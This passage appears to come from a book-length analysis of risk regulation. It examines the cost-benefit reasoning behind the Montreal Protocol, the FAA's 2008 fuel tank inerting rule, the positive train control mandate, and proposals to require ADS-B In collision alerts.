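| Costs | up to $13 billion | $12–27 billion | $21–40 billion |
| Benefits ÷ costs | about 100 | 126–283 | 89–170 |

(The memo used 1987 dollars and the EPA used 1985 dollars.)

The estimated number of deaths more than tripled in fifteen months, probably in part because the EPA raised its forecast of CFC growth during that time, after production in 1986 and 1987 rose faster than it expected. Estimates that change this much are too imprecise to rely on as counts of lives, but the benefits exceeded the costs by so much that the estimates didn't need to be precise.

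The EPA's tables also give a cost, which Moore lacked, for the step that had divided the cabinet. Going from a 20 percent cut to a 50 percent cut would prevent about 80,000 more deaths, close to Moore's figure of 78,700. It would add about $92 billion in benefits and between $1 billion and $10 billion in costs, so the added benefits would be at least nine times the added costs.

The first step did so much more because most of the danger came from growth in CFC use. The EPA expected that without controls, use would grow by about 4 percent a year until 2000, then 2.5 percent a year until 2050. Ozone would fall by only 1 percent by 2000 and 4.6 percent by 2025, but 15.7 percent by 2050 and at least 50 percent by 2075. The analysts capped the loss at 50 percent because they couldn't trust the model beyond that. A freeze alone would hold the loss in 2075 to 6.9 percent, even though some countries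 would not take part.

The analysts then tested their result under less favorable assumptions. At a discount rate of 6 percent, the deaths prevented were worth only $54 billion, but costs fell to $5 billion, so the benefits were still more than ten times the costs. If medical advances cut death rates from all causes by three-quarters by 2100 among people aged 35 and over, the benefits were $1,110 billion and the costs $21 billion. If the United States acted alone, the benefits were about 65 times the costs, although the world would still lose nearly half its ozone by 2100.

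They were less thorough about growth in CFC use, the assumption that mattered most. Their slower case reduced it only from about 4 percent a year to 3.4 percent, and only until 2000. Yet the EPA's risk assessment had found that if CFC use stayed level while methane and other gases kept increasing, total ozone would dip slightly and then rise. Across all its scenarios, the effect on Americans born through 2075 ranged from over 200 million extra cases of skin cancer to about 6.5 million fewer. The forecast of disaster therefore depended on a guess about markets, that people would buy more and more CFCs for decades. The guess was reasonable, since the world was getting richer and people wanted refrigerators.

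The EPA left the Antarctic hole out of its analysis. The agency knew about the Ozone Trends Panel's findings but thought it was too early to include them in its model. So the official American case for the treaty depended entirely on forecasts, even after the hole had become front-page news and scientists had explained it.

### What happened to the ozone layer

The treaty largely worked. If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica. These dates, given in the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, come from the 2022 scientific assessment, one of a regular series that the organization sponsors with the UN's environment programme. The full 2026 assessment is due on 31 December, according to NOAA, the American ocean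 and atmosphere agency.

WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, with a peak loss of 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010. A single year proves little, because the hole varies naturally. Wang (2026), in *世界气象组织：全球臭氧层恢复持续见效*, reports that ozone was below average that year over a large area from Greenland to northern Japan, and WMO doesn't treat that as a sign of failure. Levels of ozone-depleting chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere are better evidence. They peaked around 2000 and have since fallen by about a third, relative to the level before the hole appeared.

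The treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, because its drafters assumed that only about 0.5 percent would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) argues that emissions from industry are now slowing the ozone layer's recovery.

To estimate how much harm the treaty prevented, researchers simulate the "world avoided", in which there was no treaty and CFC use kept growing. The National Security Archive cites an EPA estimate that the treaty will have prevented about 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. This is fewer than the agency expected in 1988, but more than 200 times the number needed to justify Moore's $13 billion. Nobody can check the estimate directly because, like the forecasts of the 1980s,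 it depends on an assumption about how much CFC people would have used without the treaty.

Scientists can check the chemistry, and it has held up well. Ozone fell as CFCs accumulated and began to recover after the world stopped making most of them. The models' worst error was failing to predict the ozone hole, which meant they underestimated the danger.

### The argument that the danger was minor

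Eleven years after Montreal, Lieberman argued that the danger had been greatly exaggerated and that the treaty's benefits might be negligible. He accepted that many scientists thought CFCs destroyed some ozone. But most long-term measurements showed no increase in UV-B at ground level, and no published study had found extra skin cancers, blind animals or failed crops caused by thinner ozone. Researchers who looked for harm in Punta Arenas, the Chilean city near the edge of the ozone hole, found none.

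Lieberman was right that some campaigners and politicians had claimed to see damage that wasn't there. Al Gore, for example, had written of blind rabbits in Patagonia, a claim that even Greenpeace later gave up. But the lack of visible harm by 1998 was no evidence against the EPA forecast that had justified the treaty, because there would have been almost none by then even if the forecast had been exactly right. The EPA expected an ozone loss of just 1 percent by 2000 without any controls, compared with 0.8 percent under the treaty, and skin cancer develops slowly, after years of exposure.

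This also answers his question of how decades of unrestricted use could do no noticeable harm while "a few additional years" would suddenly do a great deal. The forecast covered many more decades of growing use of gases that take a century to disappear, and most of the predicted damage came after 2050.

Lieberman's point about UV-B is harder to dismiss. A common rule is that a 1 percent loss of ozone lets in 2 percent more UV-B, so if ozone over the northern hemisphere had thinned by 1.7 to 3 percent, UV-B should have risen by roughly 3 to 6 percent. Most instruments had not detected this increase. Lieberman acknowledges that many scientists thought clouds and air pollution varied too much for so small a change to be detectable. That explanation is plausible, but an important step in the argument still lacked direct confirmation.

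Lieberman also compared the danger to moving closer to the equator, where UV-B is stronger. By his figures, UV-B rises about 1 percent every six miles, so the 10 percent increase he took as the worst case was like moving 60 miles south, which people do without worrying. But the EPA's forecast without controls was far worse than that, and a risk too small to worry one person can still kill many when everyone faces it. Americans had about 500,000 cases a year of the common, rarely fatal kinds of skin cancer. By the EPA's estimates, 10 percent more UV-B would add 50,000 to 150,000 cases, and about 1 percent of those people would die, hardly any of them knowing that ozone was involved. That makes 500 to 1,500 deaths a year, or $1.5 billion to $4.5 billion at the EPA's value of $3 million per life.

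His best scientific objection concerned melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer. Research in 1993 suggested that most melanomas are caused by wavelengths that ozone doesn't block. If so, the EPA was wrong to count them. But the EPA had forecast about 890,000 extra melanoma cases and 3.7 million extra deaths from all skin cancers. Even if all those melanoma patients were expected to die, removing them would leave about 2.8 million deaths.

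Lieberman's critique is therefore a good answer to people who said in the early 1990s that disaster had already begun, but a much weaker answer to the reasoning of 1987. To refute that reasoning, he would have had to show either that CFC use was about to level off without a treaty or that ozone loss would stay small however much CFC people released, and he showed neither. He also complained about the cost of the phase-out and about producers such as DuPont that supported it, but the treaty could be worth having even if it was expensive and some companies profited from it.

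### Whether ozone was a low-probability risk

The chemical plants in the invented case will probably never have an accident, and everyone involved knows it. With ozone, the modellers' main forecast in 1987 was that severe damage would occur if CFC use kept growing as expected. The damage would build up over decades rather than come from a single disaster that might never happen. The uncertainty was about whether the forecast was right.

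A sceptical official could have cited that doubt to give the theory a low probability. But on Moore's figures the first step was worth its cost if the probability was above 1 in 100, and even Hodel's allies would have struggled to defend a lower figure for a theory that had held up since 1974. The treaty is therefore a good precedent for acting on a well-supported forecast before anyone has proved it, at least when the cost is small compared with the expected harm. It gives much less support to expensive rules against disasters that most experts think will never happen.

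The Antarctic hole comes closest to a low-probability catastrophe. It was severe, it developed within a few years, and no model had included it. Neither Moore's calculation nor the EPA's counted it. Both justified cutting CFCs on the basis of a slow, worldwide loss of ozone, and the same cuts turned out to be the remedy for the hole as well.

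## Aircraft fuel tanks: a rule whose measured benefits fell short of its cost

The FAA issued its fuel tank rule in July 2008 even though its own economists put the benefits at $657 million and the costs at $1,012 million, or about 65 cents of benefit for each dollar spent. The rule lacked the margin of the ozone decision, which would have been the same even if the forecasts had been wrong by a factor of ten. Anyone who cites the fuel tank rule as a precedent has to explain why a regulator may impose costs that exceed the expected benefits.

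### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators already had a standard for very unlikely disasters, and it applies regardless of cost. If a failure in an aircraft's systems would be catastrophic, which normally means losing the aircraft and killing people on board, the manufacturer must show that the failure is "extremely improbable", meaning a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. Some researchers now propose this kind of target for AI.

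FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guide for manufacturers, traces the figure to the British regulators who certified Concorde. In the 1960s they reasoned as follows:

1. Severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours.
2. Faults in the design of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, so Concorde should have a severe accident from that cause less than once in 10 million hours.
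3. Adding up the probability of every hazard was impractical, so they assumed that there were at most 100 potentially catastrophic system failures and gave each an equal share, which came to one in a billion.

The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982 and has kept the figure because aircraft designed to it have proved acceptably safe. But the figure rests on a rough estimate (the tenth) and an assumption (the 100), not on what passengers would be willing to pay for this much safety.

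To apply the standard, engineers list the ways a system could fail, sort them by severity and estimate how often each would happen. A failure that significantly reduces safety margins may happen up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, and one that could kill or seriously injure a few people may happen up to about once in 10 million. As in Judge Wright's opinion on leaded petrol, the worse the harm, the smaller the chance the regulator tolerates. Engineers usually reach one in a billion by designing the system so that two things would have to fail together. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that a backup valve has broken without anyone noticing, and the main valve fails once in a million hours, the aircraft loses both about once in a billion hours. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) set new limits on such hidden failures, because the old rules had long allowed designs in which one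 hidden failure and one further failure could cause a disaster.

No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, and a calculated probability of one in a billion doesn't satisfy FAA guidance if experience shows that the failure can happen. These requirements matter because the airlines later argued that fuel tanks already met the numerical target.

### From TWA 800 to the rule

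On 17 July 1996 TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded shortly after taking off from New York, killing all 230 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, concluded that fuel vapour had exploded in the centre wing tank, which lies in the fuselage between the wings. It never established for certain what ignited the vapour, but the most likely cause was a short circuit outside the tank that sent too much voltage down the wires of the fuel gauge.

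Thousands of airliners had a similar tank. Air-conditioning equipment underneath warms the tank, and airlines often fly with it almost empty, which leaves a large space for vapour and air. According to the FAA, these heated tanks were flammable 12 to 24 percent of the time, while Airbus gave a figure of 8 to 12 percent for its own. Two other tanks had exploded, both in Boeing 737s on the ground, at Manila in 1990 and Bangkok in 2001, killing nine people in total. In all three explosions, the temperature was above 80°F (27°C) and the tank held little but leftover fuel.

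An explosion needs fuel vapour, oxygen and a spark. Regulators had always concentrated on preventing the spark, and they continued to do so after TWA 800. Flight International counted 40 FAA orders on fuel system safety, mostly about wiring. In 2001 the FAA also issued a regulation, SFAR 88, that required manufacturers to search their designs for anything that might ignite a tank and fix it.

The Safety Board had asked in December 1996 for something more, a way of keeping the vapour itself from being explosive. Inerting does this by removing oxygen:

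1. The system draws compressed air from the engines.
2. The air passes through a bundle of hollow fibres, whose walls let oxygen escape more easily than nitrogen.
3. The nitrogen-rich air that is left flows into the tank and pushes out ordinary air.
4. Once oxygen makes up less than about 12 percent of the gas in the tank, compared with 21 percent in ordinary air, a spark can no longer set off an explosion.

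High cost estimates delayed inerting. The Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee's *Fuel Tank Harmonization Working Group Final Report* (1998), which industry and regulators wrote together, estimated that inerting would cost $20 billion or more over ten years. In 2001, after the Bangkok explosion, a second working group still advised against it in a draft report. Flight International quoted Carol Carmody, the Safety Board's acting chairman, as disappointed that a cost-benefit analysis had led to that advice. FAA engineers then developed a far cheaper system and tested it on Boeing and Airbus jets. The agency proposed a rule in November 2005 and issued it in July 2008.

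The rule left the choice of technology open but required that the affected tanks be flammable no more than 3 percent of the time, with a separate 3 percent limit for the ground and climb phases on hot days. Airlines had nine years to equip their existing passenger jets and had to equip half of them within six.

### The FAA's sum

The FAA calculated the benefits in these steps:

1. Without any of the measures taken since TWA 800, aircraft with heated tanks would have one explosion per 100 million flight hours.
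2. The passenger aircraft that the rule covered would fly 364 million hours between 2008 and 2042, which gives 3.64 explosions.
3. The earlier work on sparks would prevent half of them, leaving 1.82.
4. Installation would take years, so only about 303 million of the hours would be on aircraft with inerting. The rule would therefore prevent about 1.52 explosions, and the other 0.3 could still happen.
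5. Four explosions in five would happen in flight and kill an average of 142 people, and the fifth would happen on the ground and kill 14. At $5.5 million per life, plus the aircraft and other losses, the average explosion would cost $696 million.
6. Each explosion would also frighten people away from flying, at a cost to the industry of $292 million. That brings the total to about $1 billion.
7. Preventing 1.52 explosions is therefore worth about $1.5 billion, but on average the benefit would arrive more than a decade later. Discounted at 7 percent a year, it comes to $657 million.

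The costs came to $2,176 million before discounting and $1,012 million after. About half was for designing, buying and installing the equipment. Most of the rest was for maintenance, replacement parts and the extra fuel the systems would burn.

The rule's benefits therefore fell $355 million short of its cost. The FAA estimated that the rule would cost about $10 million for each life saved, nearly twice the value the agency placed on a life. With everything else unchanged, the rule would have broken even if the original explosion rate had been about one per 65 million hours.

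The most uncertain input was the share of explosions that the earlier measures against sparks would prevent. The table shows how much the result depended on that share, with each life still valued at $5.5 million.

| Explosions prevented by earlier measures | Benefits at 7% (cost $1,012 million) | Benefits at 3% (cost $1,509 million) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $989 million | $1,658 million |
| 50% | $657 million | $1,141 million |
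| 75% | $330 million | $517 million |

The FAA also tried values of $3 million and $8 million per life, which made 18 combinations in all. Benefits exceeded costs in three of them, all under the assumption that the earlier measures would prevent only a quarter of explosions.

Someone could defend the rule on ordinary cost-benefit grounds by choosing different values. Four years later, Viscusi and Zeckhauser valued a life at about $9 million. At that figure, if the earlier measures prevented half of explosions, the benefits would be roughly $900 million at a 7 percent discount rate, still less than the costs. At 3 percent, which White House guidance also allowed, the benefits would be about $1,550 million against costs of $1,509 million, and the rule would just pass. The FAA didn't make this argument, and defended the rule while accepting figures that put its costs above its benefits.

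### How likely an explosion was

Nobody can have 1.52 explosions. The figure is an average over many possible futures, and the *Poisson distribution* converts it into probabilities. If rare events happen independently and the expected number is *λ*, the probability of exactly *k* of them is *e^(−λ)·λ^k/k!*. With *λ* at 1.52, the probabilities are:

| Preventable explosions, 2008–2042 | Probability |
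|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| One | 33% |
| Two | 25% |
| Three or more | 20% |

On the FAA's assumptions, there was a 78 percent chance of at least one explosion that the rule would prevent. FAA officials went further and called future explosions "virtually certain". That is fair if nobody had done anything since TWA 800, because 3.64 explosions would then be expected, with a 97 percent chance of at least one. With the earlier measures, the expected number is halved and the chance falls to 84 percent, and the rule would come too late to prevent some of those explosions.

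Although a preventable explosion was likely, the FAA's simulations gave the rule only a 26 percent chance of producing benefits greater than its costs (another passage of its analysis has 23 percent). Each prevented explosion was worth about $430 million after discounting, so it would usually take three to cover the rule's cost of $1,012 million. A single one could do so only if it was early and large, such as the agency's example of an in-flight explosion before 2012 with 190 people on board. But the rule could prevent such an explosion only on an aircraft that already had the system, and airlines had until 2014 to equip half of their existing jets.

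### The airlines' case

On 28 April 2008 the Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade group, took its objections to OIRA, the White House review office. In its *Briefing for Susan E. Dudley* (2008), the group asked Dudley, who headed OIRA, to make the FAA withdraw the proposal.

The association first objected to the explosion rate the FAA had assumed. Aircraft with heated tanks had flown about 420 million hours through 2005 and had three explosions, or one per 140 million hours. The FAA's 2005 proposal had assumed one per 60 million, which implied that seven explosions should already have happened. The objection was good, and the FAA changed its assumption to one per 100 million, the rate Boeing recommended.

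The association thought the new rate was still too high, but three explosions are too few to show that. A rate of one per 100 million hours would produce 4.2 explosions on average in 420 million hours, with a 40 percent chance of three or fewer. Three explosions in that time are compatible with any true rate from about one per 50 million hours to one per 700 million. The association's rate was also biased too low, because it counted several years in which airlines were already removing sources of sparks, which the FAA put at about 170 million hours. Leaving those hours out gives one explosion per 83 million hours, and giving them half weight gives one per 112 million, so 100 million is a sensible round figure.

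The association's second argument mattered more. The FAA had asked Sandia National Laboratories, a government research centre, to assess the work on sparks. According to the Air Transport Association, Sandia found that this work had cut the risk tenfold, which would mean preventing 90 percent of explosions. The rate would then fall from one explosion per 140 million hours to one per 1.4 billion, and fuel tanks would meet the one-in-a-billion target without inerting.

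The FAA cited the same laboratory, Sandia, for nearly the opposite conclusion, that 50 percent was a reasonable estimate and 75 percent too optimistic. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. Sandia used fault trees, diagrams of how individual failures combine to cause an accident, which can include only the failures that somebody has thought of. The FAA's best evidence was a list of failures that nobody had anticipated. After manufacturers finished their searches, engineers learned that a loose screw could fall into an Airbus fuel pump and cause a spark. An airline flew a Boeing 777 for over 30 days with an open hole between the centre tank and the wheel well, where hot brakes could have ignited the fuel. In 2006 a wing tank exploded on a Boeing 727 on the ground at Bangalore, after mechanics had fitted protective sleeves to its wiring. Early findings suggested that the sleeves had worn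 out and created the danger.

These cases make the 90 percent figure hard to believe. Under the FAA's guidance, experience of this kind outweighs a calculated probability of one in a billion. But the cases don't show that the right figure is 50 percent, because a list of newly discovered faults doesn't show how often such faults cause explosions.

The dispute over Sandia also matters less than it seems to, because neither side's main estimate showed benefits exceeding costs. On the FAA's figures, the benefits were 65 cents for each dollar of cost. With the association's figures for the explosion rate and the earlier measures, and the FAA's for everything else, they would fall to about $94 million, or 9 cents per dollar.

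Even on the assumptions of the 2005 proposal, including the high explosion rate, the Air Transport Association counted $507 million in benefits against $814 million in costs. In its breakdown by aircraft size, narrow-body jets such as the 737 accounted for most of the cost and returned 54 cents in benefits per dollar, while larger aircraft returned about 90 cents. On those assumptions, a rule for larger aircraft alone would have come close to breaking even. The FAA compared its final rule with eight alternatives. The alternatives distinguished passenger from cargo aircraft and new aircraft from old, but none separated large aircraft from small.

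The association argued that a 1993 executive order lets agencies regulate only after a "reasoned determination" that benefits justify costs. The FAA formally made that determination. The order doesn't require measured benefits to exceed costs, and a clause that the association's slide omitted recognises that some benefits and costs are hard to quantify. But an agency that relies on this clause should be able to name the unmeasured benefit that makes up the difference between measured benefits and costs.

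### The FAA's replies

Lost public confidence can't make up the shortfall, because the $657 million in benefits already includes it. Air travel falls for two or three months after a major crash, and the FAA used a study of Taiwanese airlines to put the loss at $292 million per explosion. That figure may be too high, because people who stay at home spend some of the money on other things, so other businesses gain part of what the airlines lose. The FAA used the same reasoning when airlines tried to count the revenue they would lose while mechanics worked on their aircraft, replying that passengers would fly with a competitor. Without the confidence effect, the benefits drop to about $406 million.

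The FAA left some possible benefits out of its main analysis. Preventing an accidental explosion might also prevent people from mistaking it for a terrorist attack and grounding flights across the country, as happened in part in Britain when police uncovered a plot in August 2006. An inert tank might also limit the damage from a real bomb. The FAA judged the first benefit too speculative to include and didn't put a figure on the second. For the rule's benefits to match its cost, these omitted benefits would have to be worth $355 million in present value, or about $230 million for each explosion prevented after discounting. That is conceivable, since the shutdown of American airspace after the attacks of September 2001 was enormously expensive. But the FAA had no evidence of how likely such a reaction was, and it didn't claim that the omitted benefits were large enough to make up the difference.

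Instead, it relied on a policy of addressing a safety threat whenever someone finds a practicable solution, especially if the threat is catastrophic. The rule does well by this test because engineers had shown that inerting worked, and it would cost about $7 per flight hour before discounting, or about five cents per passenger on an average flight. This reasoning resembles Gardiner's condition that a precaution should cost little compared with the harm it averts.

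But almost any single safety measure looks affordable when its cost is spread over enough tickets. FedEx told the agency that money for safety was limited and should go where it would do the most good. If some other measure could save a life for $5 million, spending the same billion dollars on it would save twice as many people. The policy of acting on every practicable solution gives officials no way to make that comparison, and Sunstein's worry about many individually defensible precautions applies directly to that policy.

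The FAA also didn't follow the policy consistently. Inerting is just as practicable on cargo jets, but the agency didn't make airlines fit it to existing ones because, with only two people on board, it would have cost about $31 billion per life saved. Pilots' groups objected that the value of a pilot's life shouldn't depend on what the aircraft carries. Yet the rule did cover newly built cargo jets, at about $17 billion per life saved. Including them added $37 million to the rule's cost and less than $1 million to its benefits. Even a regulator who thought the passenger rule worthwhile would struggle to defend that part.

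### Why a low chance of payoff proves little

The FAA estimated a 23 percent chance that the rule's benefits would exceed its costs and called that chance "substantial", while the airlines presented similar figures as a reason to drop the rule. In the Air Transport Association's simulations, the chance was 23 percent under the assumptions of the 2005 proposal and 8 percent assuming one explosion per 140 million flight hours.

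Neither side should have given these percentages much weight. The rule for the five chemical companies was worth its cost on average, even though it had a 97 percent chance of preventing nothing in 30 years. Most good protection against rare disasters has a low chance of preventing one, just as most people who insure their houses never have a fire.

But this doesn't justify a rule that costs $1,012 million and has an average benefit of $657 million. That average already includes the 26 percent of cases in which the rule prevents several explosions or an especially bad one, so citing them again counts them twice. With the same cost and average benefit, the rule would be a poor investment whether the chance of its benefits exceeding its cost were 3 percent or 26 percent.

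The one argument that would help justify the rule is that society should pay more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster, as homeowners do when they buy fire insurance. The FAA would have needed to justify paying 54 percent more. Homeowners pay extra because a fire could ruin them. A crash that kills 142 people is terrible, but it doesn't threaten the country's ability to recover, so this argument is much weaker for fuel tanks than for a pandemic or a nuclear war. It would need another basis, such as the view that 142 deaths in one crash are worse than 142 deaths in separate accidents. Many people seem to feel this way, but the FAA didn't argue for it.

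### The record since 2008

No passenger jet of the kind the rule covers is known to have had a fuel tank explosion in the fifteen years after the rule took effect. Supporters can argue that inerting worked and critics that the danger had already passed, and the record fits both explanations almost equally well.

On the FAA's forecast, American passenger jets would fly about 61 million hours without inerting before the last of them was fitted with it or retired. At the FAA's estimated rate of one explosion per 200 million such hours, the expected number in that time was 0.3, and the chance of none was 74 percent. At the airlines' estimate of one per 1.4 billion, the chance of none was 96 percent. Since there were no explosions, someone who thought the two sides equally likely to be right in 2008 should now favour the airlines, but only by about 56 to 44. A single explosion would have been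 much stronger evidence, because it was about five times as likely on the FAA's figures as on the airlines'.

Further years without an explosion on American aircraft will add very little evidence, because nearly all of them now have inerting and both sides would expect no explosions. Aircraft that never received it would provide a better test. In 2008 European regulators had not decided to require it on existing jets, so many continued to fly without it. But it would take about 700 million hours without an explosion on such aircraft to favour the airlines' figure by 20 to 1, and the world's entire fleet with heated tanks had flown only about 420 million hours by the end of 2005.

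Using its own estimate of the explosion rate, the FAA calculated that the rule's benefits would fall $355 million short of its cost. Even conclusive proof that the estimate was correct would therefore not show that the rule was worth its cost.

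## Whether such rules come only after a disaster: train control and collision alerts

The FAA set out to make fuel tanks less flammable after TWA Flight 800 exploded. If democracies impose heavy costs on companies only after people have died, rules like this one offer little guidance on a danger that hasn't killed anyone yet, even where the calculations behind them were sound.

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland defined a *focusing event* as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. Before such an event, the companies that would pay for a rule can often keep it off the agenda. Afterwards, reporters ask why nobody prevented the harm, and people who already have a remedy to propose get a hearing. Congress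 had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year.

Birkland didn't think a disaster was enough by itself to change policy. He found that earthquakes had more effect on federal policy than hurricanes did, partly because a community of scientists and engineers had earthquake proposals to promote.

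A disaster also partly overcomes the problem Olson described, because afterwards the victims' families know one another and reporters want to talk to them. The families often campaign for years, which self-interest doesn't explain, since they gain no more from a new rule than any other traveller does.

### Positive train control

Positive train control automatically slows or stops a train if the driver passes a red signal, takes a curve too fast or approaches a switch left in the wrong position. A computer in the locomotive exchanges data with trackside equipment and the dispatchers' office to track where the train is, how fast it may go and how far ahead it may travel. Railroad representatives told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that installing the system was the biggest change in their industry since diesel replaced steam (GAO, *Positive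 Train Control*, 2013).

The Federal Railroad Administration favored positive train control but wouldn't require it. *Positive Train Control Systems (RRR)* (2012) explains that the agency had repeatedly concluded that the direct safety benefits could not justify an immediate mandate. In January 2005, a crew left a switch in the wrong position at Graniteville, South Carolina, and the resulting accident killed nine people and sent 554 to hospital. Two months later, the agency issued rules that let railroads install the systems voluntarily.

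On 12 September 2008 a commuter train in the Chatsworth district of Los Angeles passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Congress was already working on rail safety bills, and the Rail Safety Improvement Act became law 34 days after the collision. The Act gave railroads until the end of 2015 to install positive train control on main lines that carried passengers or materials poisonous to inhale. The mandate covered 37 railroads and more than 60,000 miles of track.

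The agency then had to estimate the costs and benefits of a rule it was required to issue. It put the 20-year cost at $13.2 billion with a 3 percent discount rate and $9.5 billion with a 7 percent rate. GAO's *Department of Transportation, Federal Railroad Administration* (2010) gives the corresponding benefits as $674 million and $440 million. That is about 5 cents of benefit for each dollar of cost, compared with 65 cents for the fuel tank rule.

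Spread evenly over the 20 years, the cost is about $900 million a year at either discount rate. At $10 million per life, the systems would have to prevent 90 deaths a year for the lives saved alone to cover that cost. Between 2003 and 2012, American train accidents killed about 10 people a year, excluding trespassers and collisions at road crossings. The agency also hoped that better data would let railroads run trains more efficiently. Those gains would have had to be worth about $9 billion for the rule to break even, and the railroads told Congress there would be none.

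A supporter of the mandate could still point to the risk of a disaster much worse than Chatsworth, such as a train releasing poisonous gas in a city center. If such a release killed 10,000 people, the loss would be $100 billion, and the mandate would break even by preventing one about every 115 years. No American railway accident has killed nearly that many people, though one still could. Congress covered lines that carried poisonous materials, but it set no target for the risk and didn't ask for an estimate of it.

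After the rule came out, the Association of American Railroads sued over track that had carried poisonous materials in 2008 but would no longer carry them, or any passengers, by the end of 2015. The rule let a railroad leave such track unequipped only if it passed two tests showing that the remaining risk was low. The agency settled the case in 2011 and dropped the tests a year later, so railroads no longer had to install the equipment on about 10,000 miles of track. It justified the change by noting that the savings were 23 times the lost safety benefits.

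| 20-year totals at a 7% discount rate | Whole rule (2010 estimate) | Lines dropped in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of equipping | $9,548 million | $620 million |
| Benefits | $440 million | $27 million |
| Benefit per dollar | 4.6 cents | 4.3 cents |

The dropped lines were much less risky per mile than the rest, as the agency said, but they were also cheaper to equip, so per dollar they were almost as good an investment as the network as a whole. The agency could have used the same reasoning to exempt nearly every line if the Act had allowed it.

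The railroads missed the deadline. They had to develop more than 20 major components, many of which didn't exist in finished form, and get them to work together, including on other railroads' tracks. By the end of 2012 they had spent $2.8 billion and fully equipped less than 1 percent of the locomotives that needed train control. The freight railroads expected to spend about $8 billion in total and the commuter railroads at least $2 billion. Only one of the four largest freight railroads told GAO that it would finish on time.

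In May 2015 a speeding Amtrak train derailed in Philadelphia, killing eight people. Despite the crash, Congress postponed the deadline five months later to the end of 2018, with up to two more years for railroads that had made enough progress. It did so because several railroads had warned that they would otherwise stop carrying passengers and poisonous materials rather than break the law. The last required systems came into service in December 2020, twelve years after Chatsworth.

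The clearest evidence on what positive train control prevents comes from accidents during the delay. Investigators concluded that it would have prevented the Philadelphia derailment and two others, in New York in 2013 and Washington state in 2017. The three accidents killed 15 people. That list is incomplete, but at $10 million per life those deaths come to $150 million, a sixth of one year's cost. The record since 2020 adds little so far, because train accidents already killed so few people that a drop of several deaths a year could be chance.

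### The collision over the Potomac

Aircraft flying near busy American airports must carry Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B) Out, equipment that continually broadcasts their position and speed. No rule has required ADS-B In, which receives those broadcasts so that pilots can see nearby traffic on a screen or hear a warning about it.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has wanted a collision warning system for aircraft since 1969, when an airliner and a small plane collided in Indiana and 83 people died. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, told senators in her *Oral Testimony before the Committee on Commerce, Science, & Transportation* (2026) that airliners got their present system, TCAS, only two decades later, after Congress required it. Congress acted in 1987, the year after a collision over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people. Homendy dates the NTSB's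 call for the rapid adoption of ADS-B In to 2008. She has counted 17 such recommendations since 2006, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* (2026).

On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter on a training flight collided with an American Airlines regional jet approaching Reagan National Airport, near Washington. All 67 people aboard both aircraft died. According to the NTSB's reconstruction, ADS-B In would have warned the jet's pilots 59 seconds before the collision instead of 19, and would have warned the helicopter's crew, who got no alert, 48 seconds before. The helicopter wasn't broadcasting through ADS-B Out, but it was transmitting through another transponder. The Eno Center for Transportation reports that the jet lacked the equipment to use that information.

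Many warnings preceded the collision. FLYING's *NTSB Urges ‘Immediate Action’ at D.C. Airport Following Fatal Midair* reports more than 15,000 near misses between airliners and helicopters at the airport from October 2021 to December 2024. The NTSB used a broad definition, counting any pass within about a nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. But one airliner had come within 200 feet of a helicopter, and a working group set up afterward recommended moving or removing the helicopter route. The FAA did neither until after the collision, when it closed the section near the airport.

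Closing part of a helicopter route costs airlines almost nothing, so industry resistance can't explain that delay. The near misses did less than deaths to get officials to act. Birkland's definition covers events that only reveal the possibility of harm, but the public seldom hears about near misses, and it didn't hear about most of these.

### What the alerts cost, and who objected

American Airlines equipped more than 300 of its Airbus A321s with ADS-B In for about $50,000 each. The pilot of a small plane can use a portable receiver that costs about $400 and works with an iPad. Funk (2026) gives both figures in *Bill on NTSB-recommended aircraft locator systems fails in the House* and notes that the total cost is unclear partly because nobody has designed a system for every type of aircraft. The Eno Center for Transportation puts the cost of a receiver and display at $1,500 to $3,000.

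If 7,000 airliners needed $50,000 of work each, the total would be $350 million. Valuing each prevented death at $10 million, the work would break even by preventing 35 deaths, about half the number who died over the Potomac. If it cost five times as much because the aircraft were older types, it would have to prevent 175 deaths, and the case for equipping airliners would be doubtful. Homendy counts 281 deaths since 2008 in 211 midair collisions and losses of separation, but apart from the Washington collision those events killed about one person each on average, so most of the deaths can't have been on airliners.

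One study covering 2013 to 2017 found that aircraft with ADS-B In had 53 percent fewer accidents and 89 percent fewer fatal accidents than aircraft without it. Part of that difference may be because careful owners are more likely to buy safety equipment. Even so, a $400 receiver would be worth having in a small plane if it provided even a small fraction of the benefit the study suggests.

The Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would require ADS-B In, in December 2025. The House voted on it on 24 February 2026 under a fast-track procedure that needs a two-thirds majority. It failed by 264 votes to 133, and would have passed if one opponent had switched sides.

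The airlines' trade group, the military and the main groups for business jets and small planes had backed a rival House bill, the ALERT Act. It dealt with far more of the NTSB's 50 recommendations than the ROTOR Act did, but it did not mandate ADS-B In. It required the FAA to study which technology would be best before mandating any. A committee would negotiate the rule, and the FAA would have to adopt its recommendations. NTSB investigators thought this would seriously harm their efforts to get ADS-B In adopted.

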